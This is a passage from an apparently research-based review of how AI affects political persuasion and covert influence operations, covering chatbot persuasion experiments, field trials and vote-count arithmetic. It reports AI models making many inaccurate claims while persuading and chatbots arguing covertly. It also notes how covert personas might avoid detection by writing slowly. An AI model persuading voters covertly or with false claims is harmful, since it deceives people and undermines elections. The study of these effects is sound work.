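Removing an operation's accounts would help measure the effect of the whole operation. To measure AI's added effect, researchers need an event that takes away the AI but leaves the operators and their accounts in place.

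The closest match is a ban by an AI company. If the ban cuts off an operator's access to a model but the operator's social media accounts stay up, researchers can compare the operation's output and audience before and after with those of similar operations that kept their access. The company would have to share the date of the ban and the accounts involved, and delay telling the platforms, which might remove the accounts and end the experiment. The timing of a ban is also not random, because a company may be more likely to notice an operator who has just become more active.

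Operators can also switch quickly to a rival model, so a ban might have almost no effect even on an operation that depends heavily on AI. The comparison would then measure only the value of the model they lost. Researchers would need to confirm that AI use fell, just as Almond and colleagues confirmed that tweeting fell on holidays.

An unplanned outage has better timing, since a technical fault at a data centre is unlikely to depend on an election campaign. Operations that run models on their own computers would make a good comparison group because the outage would not affect them. But outages usually last hours, and operators may have already scheduled the day's posts. Researchers might detect slower replies or fewer new posts, but would be unlikely to detect a change in votes. Journalists and legitimate campaigns use the same models, so a long outage would also affect politics in other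 ways.

New capabilities could provide longer-lasting variation. If a model becomes fluent in a language with few speakers, operators can use it to produce convincing material in that language. Researchers could then compare towns on either side of a language border, as Cantarella and colleagues did. They would need data from several elections before the change to check that the two groups of towns had been following similar trends. Honest campaigns would also gain the new ability, so researchers would need to know which towns the covert operation had targeted.

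Operators sometimes change tools on a known date, as the propaganda site DC Weekly did when it began using AI to write its articles. Researchers can then compare audiences before and after the change, but the operators chose its timing. If they switched because they were expanding anyway, researchers could not tell how much of any later audience growth was due to AI.

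## Randomised experiments on propaganda, advertising and AI persuasion

Researchers can decide at random who sees a message instead of waiting for a natural experiment. In studies that paid people to read propaganda or talk to a persuasive chatbot, opinions often moved by 2 to 20 points within minutes. Trials in real election campaigns, however, have found effects on turnout and vote share close to zero. Much of this gap probably arises because paid participants give a message far more attention than most voters would and answer questions about it straight away.

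### What random assignment solves

Random assignment removes confounding, so researchers can compare the groups' answers directly, without weighting people on 35 traits or having to rule out that a Russian holiday might have affected American bettors in some other way.

A typical experiment still differs from an election in attention, duration and competing messages. Participants read messages that voters could scroll past. Most experiments measure opinions within minutes, but people may vote weeks after they see a message. Participants also usually have few distractions and hear one side of an argument, while voters also hear from opponents, journalists and friends.

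To narrow the attention gap, researchers can leave people free to ignore the message. They then usually report the *intention-to-treat effect*, the average difference between everyone they tried to reach and everyone they left alone. If the message does nothing to people who ignore it,

intention-to-treat effect = share who take in the message × average effect on them

Suppose a campaign uses a chatbot to text a random half of the voters on its list. One in twenty replies and has a conversation, and support for the candidate rises by 10 points among those who do. The intention-to-treat effect is 0.05 × 10, or 0.5 points. Comparing only the voters who replied with the half who got no texts would reintroduce confounding, because people who answer political texts differ from people who don't.

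### Propaganda written by GPT-3

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) was an early test that used GPT-3, a model now long out of date. The researchers took six articles from covert campaigns that probably originated in Russia or Iran. They gave GPT-3 a sentence or two with each article's main point, plus three unrelated propaganda articles to imitate, and had it write three new versions of each. In December 2021, they asked 8,221 American adults whether they agreed with the main points, such as the claim that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. Each person answered questions on four topics without reading anything and on the other two after reading an article about each.

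Among people who read no article, 24.4 per cent agreed with the propaganda's claim, compared with 47.4 per cent of those who read the real propaganda and 43.5 per cent of those who read GPT-3's versions. GPT-3's versions therefore had about 83 per cent of the original's effect. When a person discarded the two GPT-3 articles out of 18 that failed to make the intended point, agreement was 45.6 per cent among readers of the rest, and the remaining difference from the real propaganda could have been due to chance.

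Using better prompts and only the most persuasive of the three articles on each topic gave 52.7 per cent, more than the real propaganda. But Goldstein and colleagues picked those articles using the same survey answers that measured their persuasiveness, so some probably scored highest by chance. An operator without thousands of survey responses would choose less well.

The comparison between GPT-3 and human propagandists is more useful than the 23-point jump. Both sets of readers were in the same artificial situation, so the situation can't explain the difference between them, but it may explain much of the jump. Most participants had probably never thought about Saudi money for the wall, and they had just read an article asserting it. Only 38.7 per cent of readers found the real propaganda trustworthy. Agreeing with a claim about Syria a minute after reading it also doesn't show that a reader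 would change their vote.

### Conversations with chatbots in 2025

By late 2025, researchers had moved from testing single articles to testing conversations. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model that argued for it, and rated it again. The average shift was 9.4 points relative to a control group.

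Hackenburg and colleagues found that a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people about 7 points, and that a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger samples made a difference of this size easier to detect.

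The most effective instruction, to supply facts and evidence, produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, which counts against a common fear about AI microtargeting.

When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to rely on facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. Nearly 30 per cent of the claims made in those conditions were inaccurate. Lying didn't seem to help in itself, because a model told to invent information was no more persuasive than one that wasn't. The models that made the most claims were more persuasive, but they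 also got more of them wrong.

The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose which reply a small Llama model sent. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A covert operator can run a model of that size on a laptop, without a big AI company's safeguards.

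Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested persuasion about candidates as well as issues. Over 2,300 Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a 100-point scale, before and after a chatbot argued for one of them. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

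Scientific American reports stronger results among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that opposition voters moved by 10 points or more in many cases across Lin and colleagues' study and the British one. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that a chatbot also moved opinions on a Massachusetts ballot measure by a double-digit amount. Voters often have weaker views on a ballot measure than on a presidential candidate, which may be why their opinions on the measure were easier to shift.

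These scale points do not convert directly into votes. Someone whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 24 out of 100 will still vote for Trump. The same average shift could also come from a few people changing sides and many not moving at all, which would matter much more in an election.

Participants in Lin and colleagues' study knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), whereas a covert persona would not disclose that aim. Forewarning may have made participants more resistant than unsuspecting voters would be, but unlike those voters, they had also agreed to listen.

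### AI against debaters and canvassers

The largest successor to these studies so far, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared newer models with human persuaders. Its four experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026, with models that included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or a machine, which makes this setting closer to a covert operation.

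In the first two experiments, AI moved people 13.9 points compared with a control group who had a non-political chat, while ordinary online workers moved them 4.7 points. In the third experiment, professional fundraisers from a British canvassing firm moved people 6.9 points. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points, although they had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win £1,000. Some of the debaters returned for coaching built around the AI that had outperformed them, and then moved people 9.7 points.

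AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and restricted ones made about 12. Participants whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel lied to.

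In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser. So AI could change behaviour, at least when the stakes were low and people could act immediately.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, a 2026 paper by Tappin and several of the same researchers, had already found that chatbots raised the share of people who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. But it found no evidence that the chatbots' effects on attitudes and on behaviour were correlated. Measuring only opinions may therefore be a poor way to predict what people will do.

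### How quickly the effect fades

A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 British study retained between 36 and 42 per cent of the original shift. Vargiu and Nai put the share retained in Lin and colleagues' study at about a third.

For the 2026 contests, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. About two-thirds of those from the first three experiments responded. AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

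Together, these results suggest that persuasion fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If 40 per cent of an effect survives one month and the same proportion survives each month after that, the share left after five months is

0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01, or 1 per cent

In fact about 14 per cent of the change produced by AI remained, mostly after an even longer gap. The comparison is rough, because the models and issues differed and Hackenburg and colleagues had not preregistered the follow-up. But a small part of the change seems to last. It is also hard to explain as politeness, since participants had little reason, so long after the conversation, to give the answer they thought researchers wanted.

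A voter's conversation with an influence operation's persona in October could therefore still have much of its effect at a November vote, while one in January would probably have lost most of it unless the persona kept talking to the voter. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or increase it.

### A copy of TikTok

In *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) let most participants scroll away from the videos they were shown. They first searched TikTok for videos about China and identified 204 influencers who regularly presented the country favourably. About 10 per cent of these influencers' videos had reached 2.5 million views, compared with 5 per cent of videos from Chinese state media.

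These influencers were not necessarily part of an influence operation. They can earn money by praising China without government backing. The researchers estimated that the typical account eligible for TikTok's payments earned $400 to $800 a month from views, but they couldn't see whether any government paid as well. The experiment therefore measures how the content affects viewers, regardless of who is behind it.

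The researchers built an app that looked and worked like TikTok and recruited about 8,600 Americans to use it for four minutes. They randomly assigned each person to see videos by pro-China influencers, videos from Chinese state media, or placebo videos unrelated to China or politics. A fifth of participants had to watch every video, while the rest could skip videos and had feeds that mixed the pro-China videos with entertainment.

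Influencers improved people's opinion of China by 0.17 on a four-point scale when viewers had to watch and by 0.21, about 7 per cent of the scale's range, when they could skip. State media worsened opinion by 0.09 in both groups, though the drop among people who had to watch was not statistically significant. It also left viewers more upset than the placebo videos did. Incerti and colleagues had predicted that state media would improve opinion of China too.

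The influencers mostly showed modern cities, electric cars and fast trains, while state media often criticised the United States or showed Chinese military power, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the messenger from that of the message. The state media video that seemed to harm China's image most showed a policeman trying to control monkeys on a rural road, but estimates for single videos are even less reliable.

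### Why it matters that people could scroll away

In an experiment that makes everyone watch, a dull video gets as much attention as a gripping one, but on a real platform a video can persuade only the people who keep watching. People who would choose to watch may also react differently from those who wouldn't. Incerti and colleagues cite earlier research in which the people most persuaded by Chinese state television were the least likely to choose it. An experiment that forced everyone to watch would therefore overstate the channel's influence on its real audience.

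In the copy of TikTok, people who could skip videos watched an average of 28 per cent of each influencer video and 27 per cent of each state media video, compared with 20 per cent of each video from popular entertainment accounts. Pro-China content held attention fairly well, and letting people skip did not make its effect smaller.

The researchers also estimated the effect per minute, using random assignment as an instrument, as economists use a holiday or a language border. Each extra minute of influencer video raised favourability by about 0.1, so the overall effect of 0.21 implies about two minutes of viewing. People required to watch all four minutes changed no more, so either people respond more to videos they choose or the first minutes produce most of the effect.

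At the end of the experiment, the researchers invited participants to sign a petition commemorating the Tiananmen Square protests and condemning the Chinese government. Neither kind of video changed how many people clicked to sign. This was a demanding test, because someone can admire Chinese trains and still condemn the killing of protesters, but the result suggests that favourability is not a reliable measure of political action.

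The experiment still gave the videos advantages. Participants had to stay for four minutes, their feeds contained far more about China than a normal TikTok feed does, and the researchers asked for their opinions straight afterwards. But the consent form mentioned that they might see content from the Chinese government, which could have made some of them wary.

### Two million voters in a real campaign

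Field experiments run during elections, so they can deal with attention, duration and competing messages together. A common complaint about the early ones was that they tested too little advertising to produce a measurable effect.

Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) tested a whole campaign in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*. Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, spent $8.9 million on online adverts against Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states during the eight months before the 2020 election. It withheld the adverts from a random group of voters. The researchers used voter files to compare turnout among 287,735 people in that group with that of 1,711,547 people whom Acronym had targeted.

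Facebook could match only about 60 per cent of the targeted voters to accounts, and the average matched voter received 754 adverts. Because Facebook did not reveal which voters it had matched, the researchers estimated the intention-to-treat effect, counting everyone on Acronym's list whether or not any adverts reached them.

Turnout was 0.06 percentage points lower among targeted voters, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.30 to +0.17. An equivalence test ruled out an average effect larger than a third of a percentage point in either direction. If only the matched 60 per cent saw the adverts, the effect on them would be −0.06 ÷ 0.6, or −0.1 percentage points, with an interval from about −0.5 to +0.3.

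The adverts seemed to raise turnout by 0.4 percentage points among people whom a statistical model classed as leaning towards Biden, and to lower it by 0.3 points among those leaning towards Trump. The difference between the two groups was only just statistically significant. Party registration was also missing for 72 per cent of voters, so the researchers decided to divide them this way after seeing data on early voting. The pattern makes sense for a campaign that attacked one candidate, but it needs to be confirmed in another trial.

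Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues (2025), in *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment…'*, reran the analysis and got the same estimates. They also tried a causal forest, a machine-learning method that splits the sample into many small groups and estimates the effect in each. The causal forest gave larger, statistically significant effects, including on average turnout. Geissler and colleagues attribute the difference to the method and do not think it undermines the original findings. But in a randomised trial, the two methods should give similar averages. One possible reason for the gap is that some groups, such as young voters, were more likely than others to be in the group that saw no adverts, and the methods may handle this differently.

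The trial had other limits. Because of a record-keeping mistake, the researchers could analyse only voters aged 18 to 55. Acronym may also have changed some people's votes without changing whether they voted. Both groups saw plenty of other political advertising. The later *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* reports that Acronym accounted for 0.68 per cent of Facebook spending on federal races during the campaign. The trial measures the effect of adding one campaign to a crowded election, which is also what most influence operations do.

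Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that Russia's Facebook adverts in 2016, whose cost they put at $150,000, could not plausibly have changed turnout enough to affect the result. Their argument is convincing for adverts like Acronym's. It is weaker for messages that tell people to boycott an election or mislead them about how to vote, which Acronym did not use, and it leaves out the unpaid posts that made up most of the IRA's work. Still, if 754 adverts changed turnout by only a fraction of a point, the 17-point drop that Kim and colleagues estimated for one targeted group in 2016 is even harder to believe.

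*Does digital advertising affect vote choice?* (Coppock, Green and Porter, 2022) reports an earlier trial that measured effects on actual votes. The researchers randomly chose which Florida postcode areas would see a Democratic-leaning group's adverts on Facebook and Instagram before the 2018 midterms. People saw the adverts more than 1.1 million times and watched them to the end more than 100,000 times. The estimated effects on the Democrats' vote share were very small.

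### Following influencers for five months

Unlike advertisers, influencers have an audience that wants to hear from them. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive creators from August to December 2024. Some of the creators mostly discussed politics, while others made videos about subjects such as food or fashion and occasionally mentioned politics. A comparison group followed creators who avoided politics, and another group followed nobody new.

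The researchers offered some participants $20 for passing a fortnightly quiz about the creators' non-political content. These participants watched an average of 11 to 15 videos from each creator. Their political views moved left by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. People who followed the mostly political creators were several percentage points more likely to report voting for Harris, but turnout did not change. Some effects lasted into January 2025, when participants still gave more to liberal causes relative to conservative ones.

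Part of the measured difference came from the comparison group, whom the researchers paid to follow non-political creators. These people became more conservative, perhaps because they spent more time on social media when right-leaning content was doing well. Comparing the two groups therefore overstates the progressive creators' own effect. But the shift in donations also appeared when the progressive creators' followers were compared with people who followed nobody new.

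The mostly apolitical creators had about as much influence overall as the political ones, despite making far fewer political videos, and participants rated them as more trustworthy. The IRA's devotional "Army of Jesus" page worked in much the same way. An operator who patiently maintained a convincing persona might achieve something similar, and generative AI reduces the work involved. However, these creators were real people with established audiences, and participants took paid quizzes that gave them a reason to keep watching.

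Chmel and colleagues think their estimates may be too low because people form stronger bonds with creators they choose themselves. That could be true, but people who choose a political creator often already agree with that creator, which leaves less room for persuasion.

### Why effects shrink outside the laboratory

| Study | What people saw | Attention | When researchers measured it | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
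| Goldstein and colleagues | One article by GPT-3 | Asked to read it | At once | 19.1 points more agreement with its main claim |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | A nine-minute AI conversation on an issue | Paid, but could leave early | At once | 9.4 points on a 100-point scale |
| Lin and colleagues, US | A six-minute AI conversation on a candidate | Agreed to take part | At once | 3.9 points among likely Trump voters |
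| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | A 14-minute AI conversation on an issue | Paid, but could leave early | At once, then after 5–10 months | 12.9 points, falling to 1.9 |
| Incerti and colleagues | Pro-China influencers, for up to four minutes | Could skip videos | At once | 0.21 on a four-point scale |
| Chmel and colleagues | Five progressive creators, for five months | Paid for passing quizzes | Around the election and in January | 0.1–0.2 standard deviations in attitudes, none on turnout |
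| Aggarwal and colleagues | An average of 754 adverts over eight months, if matched | Could ignore them | Official turnout | −0.06 points |
| Coppock and colleagues | Adverts on Facebook and Instagram | Could ignore them | Official results | Very small |

The units differ, so readers can't use the table to rank the messages by strength. Adverts might also have changed attitudes without changing turnout. But the effects are generally largest where researchers got people to pay attention to the message and asked them about it immediately afterwards.

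Simple arithmetic shows how much these two conditions can matter. Suppose a conversation moves people 10 points. If one in twenty of the voters an operator contacts will have that conversation, and 40 per cent of the effect survives until the election, the average shift among everyone contacted is

10 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.2 points

That is close to the results of field trials, even though the conversation was as persuasive as in the laboratory. The one-in-twenty figure is only an illustration. A persona that held the attention of half its contacts would produce a shift of 2 points.

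Competing messages could shrink the effect further. If both sides use equally persuasive chatbots, their efforts may partly cancel out. Opponents can also try to discredit a chatbot. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting economic misconceptions when people thought it was politically biased. Exposing a covert persona might also make it less persuasive, although the people it had already persuaded would not necessarily return to their earlier views.

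Some of the gap between laboratory and field results also comes from the choice of subject. Many experiments use issues on which people have weak or moderate views, because those views are easier to change. By the autumn of a presidential election, most voters have heard about the candidates for months and made up their minds. This part of the gap would remain even if voters paid full attention.

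### Whether AI conversations could hold attention

Adverts may be the wrong comparison. People ignore them, but a chatbot answers people's questions and responds to their objections, so it might keep their attention even if they weren't paid. Participants in the 2025 British study could have collected their fee after two exchanges, but they averaged seven. People also talk to chatbots about politics without a campaign having to approach them.

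*Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026) describes how campaigns in the US midterms, including West Virginia Democrat Ace Parsi's, used AI to text voters, record what they cared about and sometimes try to change their minds. The systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an estimate that chatbots cost less per voter than traditional persuasion, but that traditional methods are still easier to scale up.

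Participants had signed up for a paid study, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that 14 minutes of sustained discussion is hard to reproduce elsewhere. Even staying for seven exchanges is weaker evidence of willingness to engage than it looks, because people who join paid surveys have already set aside the time. People who receive a political text from a stranger are often busy with something else.

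Covert operators also have to keep their personas from being recognised as AI. AI beat the debaters by sending nearly 300 words in less than a second, and a fake neighbour who wrote like that would quickly be exposed. The 2026 results suggest that if the persona wrote more slowly and kept its messages short, it would be about as persuasive as a well-coached debater. That would still be formidable, particularly if an operator ran thousands of such personas at once. An openly artificial chatbot does not have to hide its speed, so an operation that managed to influence a popular chatbot's answers would avoid this limit.

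Field trials could show how many people talk to a persuasive AI when nobody pays them. The University of Virginia project *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026) planned to randomise AI conversations on WhatsApp during Brazil's October 2026 elections, though it aimed to reduce belief in conspiracy theories about voting. No randomised trial of AI persuasion from the 2026 US midterm campaigns appears to have been published.

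Such a trial would have to be large, but AI makes it practical. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a half-percentage-point change in turnout when about half of people vote, a campaign would need roughly 157,000 voters in each group. If one in twenty of the voters it texted replied, the software would hold about 8,000 conversations, which would take less than a week at a rate of thousands a day.

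## Calculating how many votes an operation could move

Researchers cannot run a randomised trial of an influence operation that is already over, but they can often estimate how many people it reached and multiply that number by an effect per person taken from experiments on similar content. The result can show that an operation was too small to have mattered. It is a poor estimate of how many votes an operation did move, because the assumed effect per person could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

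### Exposure times effect

In its simplest form, the calculation is

votes changed = people exposed × share who can vote and are open to persuasion × average effect on those people

The last two terms have to match. If an experiment averaged its effect over everyone who saw a message, including people who would never change their minds, multiplying by a persuadable share would discount for those people twice. The effect should also be net, subtracting the voters a message drives away from those it wins.

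In 2019, MIT professors Sinan Aral and Dean Eckles set out a research programme along these lines. According to MIT Sloan's *New MIT paper published in "Science" outlines plan to fight election interference* (2019), they thought scientists disagreed about whether manipulation had changed elections because there was so little data on its reach and scope. Their programme has four steps: catalogue the manipulative content people were exposed to, link that exposure to voting data, estimate how much the content changed behaviour, and calculate how those changes affected election results. Eady and colleagues came fairly close to this for Twitter in 2016.

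### Vaccine headlines on Facebook

The best example of the method concerns vaccines. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how much links on Facebook reduced Americans' willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine in the first three months of 2021. They defined impact as "the combination of exposure and persuasive influence", as quoted in *Study*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

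VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes how researchers first measured persuasive influence in two survey experiments. In one, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 items that fact-checkers had debunked, and a single debunked item lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average. In the other, 10,122 people took part in a similar test of 90 widely shared vaccine articles. Separate raters judged the headlines on qualities such as plausibility, familiarity and political slant. The only quality that consistently predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was harmful.

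The researchers used that relationship to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine links that had circulated on Facebook, and combined each prediction with the link's view count. Links that fact-checkers had flagged got 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views and lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 points per US Facebook user. Unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered them by an estimated 2.28 points, 46 times as much. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports that one mainstream headline, about a doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination, got 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined.

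The smaller estimate is easy to check roughly. If each view of a flagged link lowered intentions by 1.5 points, the average across 233 million US users would be

8,700,000 × 0.015 ÷ 233,000,000 ≈ 0.0006, or 0.06 points

The total is less certain than the comparison between the two kinds of link. Survey participants read the headline in front of them, while Facebook users may scroll past it, so the true effect per view could be much smaller. That would shrink both estimates but leave the 46-fold ratio about the same. VaccineNation calls the total a lower bound because the data left out photos, videos and text posts, but this is true only if the survey's estimate of the effect per view is right.

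People also don't always do what they intend. A 2.3-point change in intentions among 233 million people is about 5.4 million people, but the researchers estimated that about 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated. They seem to have assumed that only a little over half would have acted on their intentions.

### Which assumption matters most

Suppose an operation's posts get 850,000 views. Many are repeat views, or come from bots, foreigners and children, so the number of distinct eligible voters reached is only 10 per cent of the number of views. If 1 per cent of those voters change their vote, the operation moves

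850,000 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 850 votes

Doubling any of the three inputs doubles the answer, so the one that matters most is the one researchers know least about.

| Input | Possible range | Votes changed, with the other inputs fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Views | 700,000 to 1,000,000 | 700 to 1,000 |
| Distinct eligible voters, as a share of views | 5 to 30 per cent | 425 to 2,550 |
| Share of them who change their vote | 0.05 to 5 per cent | about 43 to 4,250 |

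The first two ranges are invented, but both ends of the third come from a single study. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared a chatbot with campaign videos. In their first experiment, the chatbot and the video each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 points immediately and about 5 points after five weeks. The researchers then asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a survey effect would remain if the video were a YouTube advert that viewers could not skip. Their answers ranged from 1 to 60 per cent, with a median of 14 per cent. Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer, which reduced the video's lasting effect from 5 points to 0.05.

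That choice largely determines their comparison of costs. They estimated that adverts cost $100 per vote and chatbots $48 to $74, but they discounted only the adverts' persuasive effect and assumed that chatbots would be as persuasive in a real campaign as in the survey. With the experts' median of 14 per cent, an advert would cost about $7 per vote, far less than the chatbot. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated how well chatbots would work.

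Their evidence on reach is stronger because they bought real adverts. They advertised through Meta, Facebook's parent company, offering people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer, 73 wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advert to 130 million American adults would start about 1.1 million conversations. Even if each conversation had the full 5-point effect, that would be 57,000 votes nationwide.

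### When a chatbot has to wait for an opening

An operation that altered a popular chatbot's answers could reach the chatbot's existing users without advertising. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how persuasive such a chatbot could be. They built an AI assistant and had 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota use it for a month. For the next eight weeks, a random group of these voters got a version that argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

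The researchers chose basic income, a topic that could come up in many conversations, and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week with a chatbot. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers then added economic news and topic suggestions to the chatbot, which raised the share to 60 per cent by the end.

The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's attitudes by 0.36. On a hypothetical ballot question, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points respectively. Velez and colleagues emphasise how rarely a persuasive conversation arises in ordinary use, but the 40 per cent of people who saw no covert argument explain only part of the gap. If all of the effect came from the other 60 per cent, their average shift was 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or about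 0.057 standard deviations, which is still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark apparently persuades people much less than a discussion devoted to the subject, so multiplying the number of people who saw a remark by the effect of a full conversation would greatly overstate how many votes an operation could move.

### From votes to margins

A voter who switches from candidate A to candidate B takes one vote from A and gives one to B, which moves the margin by two. A supporter of A who stays at home or votes for a minor party moves it by only one. Suppose A would otherwise win by 1,200 votes. If 850 of A's supporters switched to B, B would win by 500. If they abstained instead, A would still win by 350.

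This matters for interpreting the Twitter study of 2016. Eady and colleagues' upper limit, a gain for Trump of 0.78 percentage points, is not directly comparable with his 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, because the first figure describes Twitter users and the second is a gap between two candidates among all voters. About 21 per cent of American adults used Twitter, so the largest shift in the whole electorate would be

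0.78 × 0.21 ≈ 0.16 points

If every change was a switch from Clinton to Trump, the margin would move by twice that, or about 0.33 points, which is less than half of Clinton's 0.77-point deficit in Wisconsin. To close that gap, the tweets would have had to switch about 1.8 per cent of Twitter users (0.77 ÷ 2 ÷ 0.21), more than double the upper limit.

The calculation assumes that the survey estimate is causal, that Twitter users were as likely to vote as everyone else, that Wisconsin resembled the country, and that the tweets influenced nobody outside Twitter. If Twitter users made up 30 per cent of voters, the limit would rise to 0.47 points. If each switched user also persuaded one person not on Twitter, the limit would be 0.66 points. Neither change alone would alter Wisconsin's result, but both together would raise the limit to 0.94 points, which would be enough to do so. However, these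 are all upper limits, and the study's central estimate was a slight loss for Trump.

Michigan's margin was smaller than Wisconsin's, at about 0.2 points, so the 0.33-point limit does not rule out that the tweets decided the result there. But Trump would have become president even if he had lost both states.

### Why a decisive effect can be invisible

An effect large enough to decide a close election can be far too small for most studies to detect. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if it exists, and researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. Suppose they randomly divide voters into two groups of *n* people, in an election where about half of voters support each candidate. The standard error of the difference between the groups is

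√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ *n* + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ *n*) = √(0.5 ÷ *n*)

An estimate is significant at the 5 per cent level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates vary by chance, so for four studies in five to pass that line, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in total. For an effect of half a percentage point,

2.8 × √(0.5 ÷ *n*) = 0.005, so *n* = 0.5 × (2.8 ÷ 0.005)² ≈ 157,000

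The study would need about 157,000 people in each group. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many, or roughly 630,000 per group. With 1,000 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more.

In Wisconsin, a switch by 0.4 per cent of voters would have moved the margin by 0.8 points and changed the winner. A simple experiment would need about 245,000 people in each group to detect a switch that small. The trial of online adverts by Aggarwal and colleagues, with 2 million voters, is one of the few that large. Its published confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.12 points, so it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average change in turnout only if the change was about a third of a point or more. Velez and colleagues' estimate of 1 point on the hypothetical ballot question has a 95 per cent interval from −1.6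 to 3.7.

Researchers need fewer participants if they ask people about their preferences beforehand, which is a big advantage of panel surveys. If these earlier answers explained 80 per cent of the variation in how people eventually voted, about 31,000 people in each group would be enough to detect a half-point effect.

Small studies can also mislead when they find a statistically significant effect, by exaggerating its size. If the true effect is half a percentage point and there are 1,000 people in each group, an estimate has to reach about 4.4 points to be significant, nearly nine times the true effect. Very large effects in small subgroups, such as the 17-point drop in turnout that Kim and colleagues estimated, therefore deserve particular suspicion.

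A study's low statistical power is not evidence that an effect exists. Someone who claims that an operation secretly decided a close race still has to show that enough voters saw it and that it plausibly changed their votes.

### What the multiplication leaves out

Average exposure can differ greatly from what most voters saw. In the invented example, 850,000 views among 85,000 voters average no more than ten each. But if all the views came from those voters and were as concentrated as views of IRA posts on Twitter, where 1 per cent of users received 70 per cent of them, 850 people would have seen about 700 posts each and everyone else about three. If those 850 were already committed to the candidate the operation favoured, most of the views would have come from people whose votes it could not gain.

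The people an operation reaches also differ from the people in experiments. Suppose a message changes the votes of 2 per cent of undecided voters and 0.1 per cent of partisans. In an experiment with equal numbers of each, the average effect would be 1.05 per cent, which implies 1,050 changed votes among 100,000 people reached. If 90,000 of those people were partisans, the operation would change only 290 votes. If most were undecided, it would change more than 1,050.

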